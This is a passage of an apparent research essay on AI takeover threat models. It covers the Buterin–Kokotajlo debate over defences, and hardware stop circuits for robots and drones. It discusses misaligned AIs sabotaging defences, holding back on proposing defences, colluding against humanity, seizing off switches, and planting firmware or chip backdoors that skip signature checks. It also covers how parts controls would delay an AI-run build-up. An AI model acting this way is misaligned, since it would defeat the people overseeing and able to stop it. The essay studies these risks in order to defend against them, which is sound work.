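In his essay, Buterin takes the pace of AI progress in *AI 2027* as given, though he expects it to be slower. He objects that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, immediate detection 3-fold and stronger immune responses 1.5-fold, for an 18-fold reduction altogether.

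Such defences can be useful without guaranteeing survival. Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. For this to work, local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, including defences against drones. The AI must also be unable to hack all these defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build them.

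He admits he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. Software developers with AI that is good at finding bugs can remove them before releasing their code. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. He thinks it may be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions. The five people who hold a fleet's keys would be an even smaller group to protect.

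In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) answers that in this ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines the leading companies absorbing, joining or crushing their competitors, so that nearly all new technology comes from AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. Those AIs would sabotage any defences that stood in their way. Demski adds that they could also fail to invent a crucial defence, or produce a poor version of it. He doubts that having even thousands of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

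Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks people might catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. Kokotajlo replies that staff would not agree on what the omission meant, since it could look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble.

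They also disagree about how much of a lead an AI would need. Davidson thinks defenders who are six months behind could still cope, because a takeover and the machines for it would take years to prepare. Kokotajlo fears that those defenders would lose. The Zero Energy results lend him some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time at a task its successors always managed. But OpenAI uses the name Sol for its lighter line of models, at least in the latest generation, so the model's age may not be the only reason it failed.

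Having several strong AIs would help less if they cooperated. Lukas Finnveden, a third commenter, points out that misaligned AIs from different companies could join forces against humanity and share the gains. Davidson sees no reason for them to side with each other over people, since any one of them could expose the rest in return for a reward. Finnveden doubts that people would credibly offer a large enough reward. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives another reason for pessimism about relying on defence, which is that biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

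Buterin warns in his essay that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences and use them to attack, so he would rather make the world less vulnerable. Kokotajlo objects that this isn't always feasible, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. Neither discusses off switches for robots, but Buterin's worry seems the more serious one for a switch that stops every robot in a country. An AI that captured the switch, like a human plotter, could disable the robots that might have opposed it. Local stop circuits with separate keys would reduce that danger, provided the same AI had not designed them all.

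### Stop circuits that AI helped design

An AI that helps engineers write a drone's firmware could leave a flaw that lets a particular message skip the signature check. If it helps lay out the chip, it could put a similar flaw in the circuit. Petrie lists design-stage backdoors among the threats to his embedded off-switches for AI chips, and would respond by auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to photograph their circuits. The photographs would not expose a flaw or a switch that is part of the design, so the auditors would have to find the flaw themselves, perhaps with tools from the same AI.

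To avoid backdoors planted by an AI, engineers could use chips designed before AI could plant them. Those chips may still contain accidental flaws, which AI models are getting better at finding, and the stock will run out.

Another approach is to keep the stop circuit so simple that people can check it completely. A circuit with 24 bits of input and memory has about 17 million possible cases, which a tester trying a million per second would finish in 17 seconds. With 64 bits, the same test would take more than half a million years. A basic timer that cuts motor power could be small enough to test in full, but a circuit that checks digital signatures is far too large. Engineers would instead need a mathematical proof that the larger circuit does what it should, and would have to trust the software that checked the proof. Buterin wants factories to design critical hardware around such checks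 from the start, and points to IRIS, an existing effort to make chips easier to verify.

Petrie also describes a lock that avoids complicated cryptography. Each circuit would hold 10,000 secret binary digits, and the authority that issues licences would keep a copy. For each licence, the circuit would pick 50 positions at random and accept only the correct digits for them. Over five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper might learn half of the secret, but would still have to guess about 25 digits for a new licence. At one attempt per second, trying all of the roughly 34 million combinations would take about a year. This design would be easier for people to understand and check, but an AI that stole the authority's copy could unlock the circuits at once.

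Having two companies each make a stop circuit, with no shared design software, would protect against a flaw that a check had missed. The motors would run only if both circuits enabled them. If each circuit had an independent 10% chance of containing a backdoor the AI could use, there would be a 1% chance that both did. If the same AI had helped design both circuits, that chance might be close to 10%. The drawback is that a fault in either circuit would disable the machine.

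Together, these measures are a good reply to Kokotajlo for an army's deployed weapons. A stop circuit is much simpler than an AI, so people can design and manufacture it without the AI's help, even if they let AI design the rest of the drone. They would have to accept the extra expense while the AI still seemed trustworthy, and keep the AI from approving suppliers or writing the test reports. These measures don't help against robots from a factory that the AI runs.

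### How much time parts controls would buy

Controls on parts are the main obstacle to an AI-run build-up, but they may only delay it. Suppose the number of robots doubles every *d* months, and that controls cut the number to a tenth of what it would have been without changing *d*. The AI then reaches any given number of robots later by

*d* × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 × *d*.

*The industrial explosion* argues that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. At that rate, a tenfold cut in the number of robots would take 3.3 years to make up. If robots doubled every three months, a rate assumed here for comparison, it would take ten months.

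| Reduction in the number of robots | Doublings gained | Delay if robots double yearly | Delay if they double every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 1 year | 3 months |
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| Hundredfold | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 20 months |

The calculation also assumes that the AI needs a fixed number of robots and that the controls hold the number available to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. That would be very hard, because most parts meet the conditions for a chokepoint poorly. The controls would also have to apply everywhere. If one country limited its production and a rival did not, the rival would have ten times as many robots.

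The assumption that the growth rate stays the same has some support. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive would hardly change this, because they are a small fraction of total output. So controls that only raise prices may not slow such an economy's growth much.

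But Binder's economy makes everything it needs, whereas the first AI-run factories would have to buy parts from outside. A missing gear can stop an assembly line however much the factory is willing to pay. Denain and Rivière expect humanoid makers to run out of precision joint gears before any other part. Even if no other industry used these gears, current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think a surge in demand could plausibly raise output 10 to 30 times by the end of 2030, so this limit is temporary too.

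Controls would gain more time if they could slow the growth rate itself. Growing from 50,000 robots to 50 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year. If a parts shortage stretched each doubling to 18 months, the same growth would take 15 years. That five-year delay is longer than the delay from a tenfold cut, and it would keep growing for as long as the shortage lasted.

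The controls therefore have to start before the AI's factories can make their own magnets and gears. After that, the AI is still delayed by the robots it was already denied, but outsiders can no longer add to the delay by refusing to sell parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries, so a delay of 3.3 years would give people enough time to build an independent plant for stop circuits, but ten months would not.
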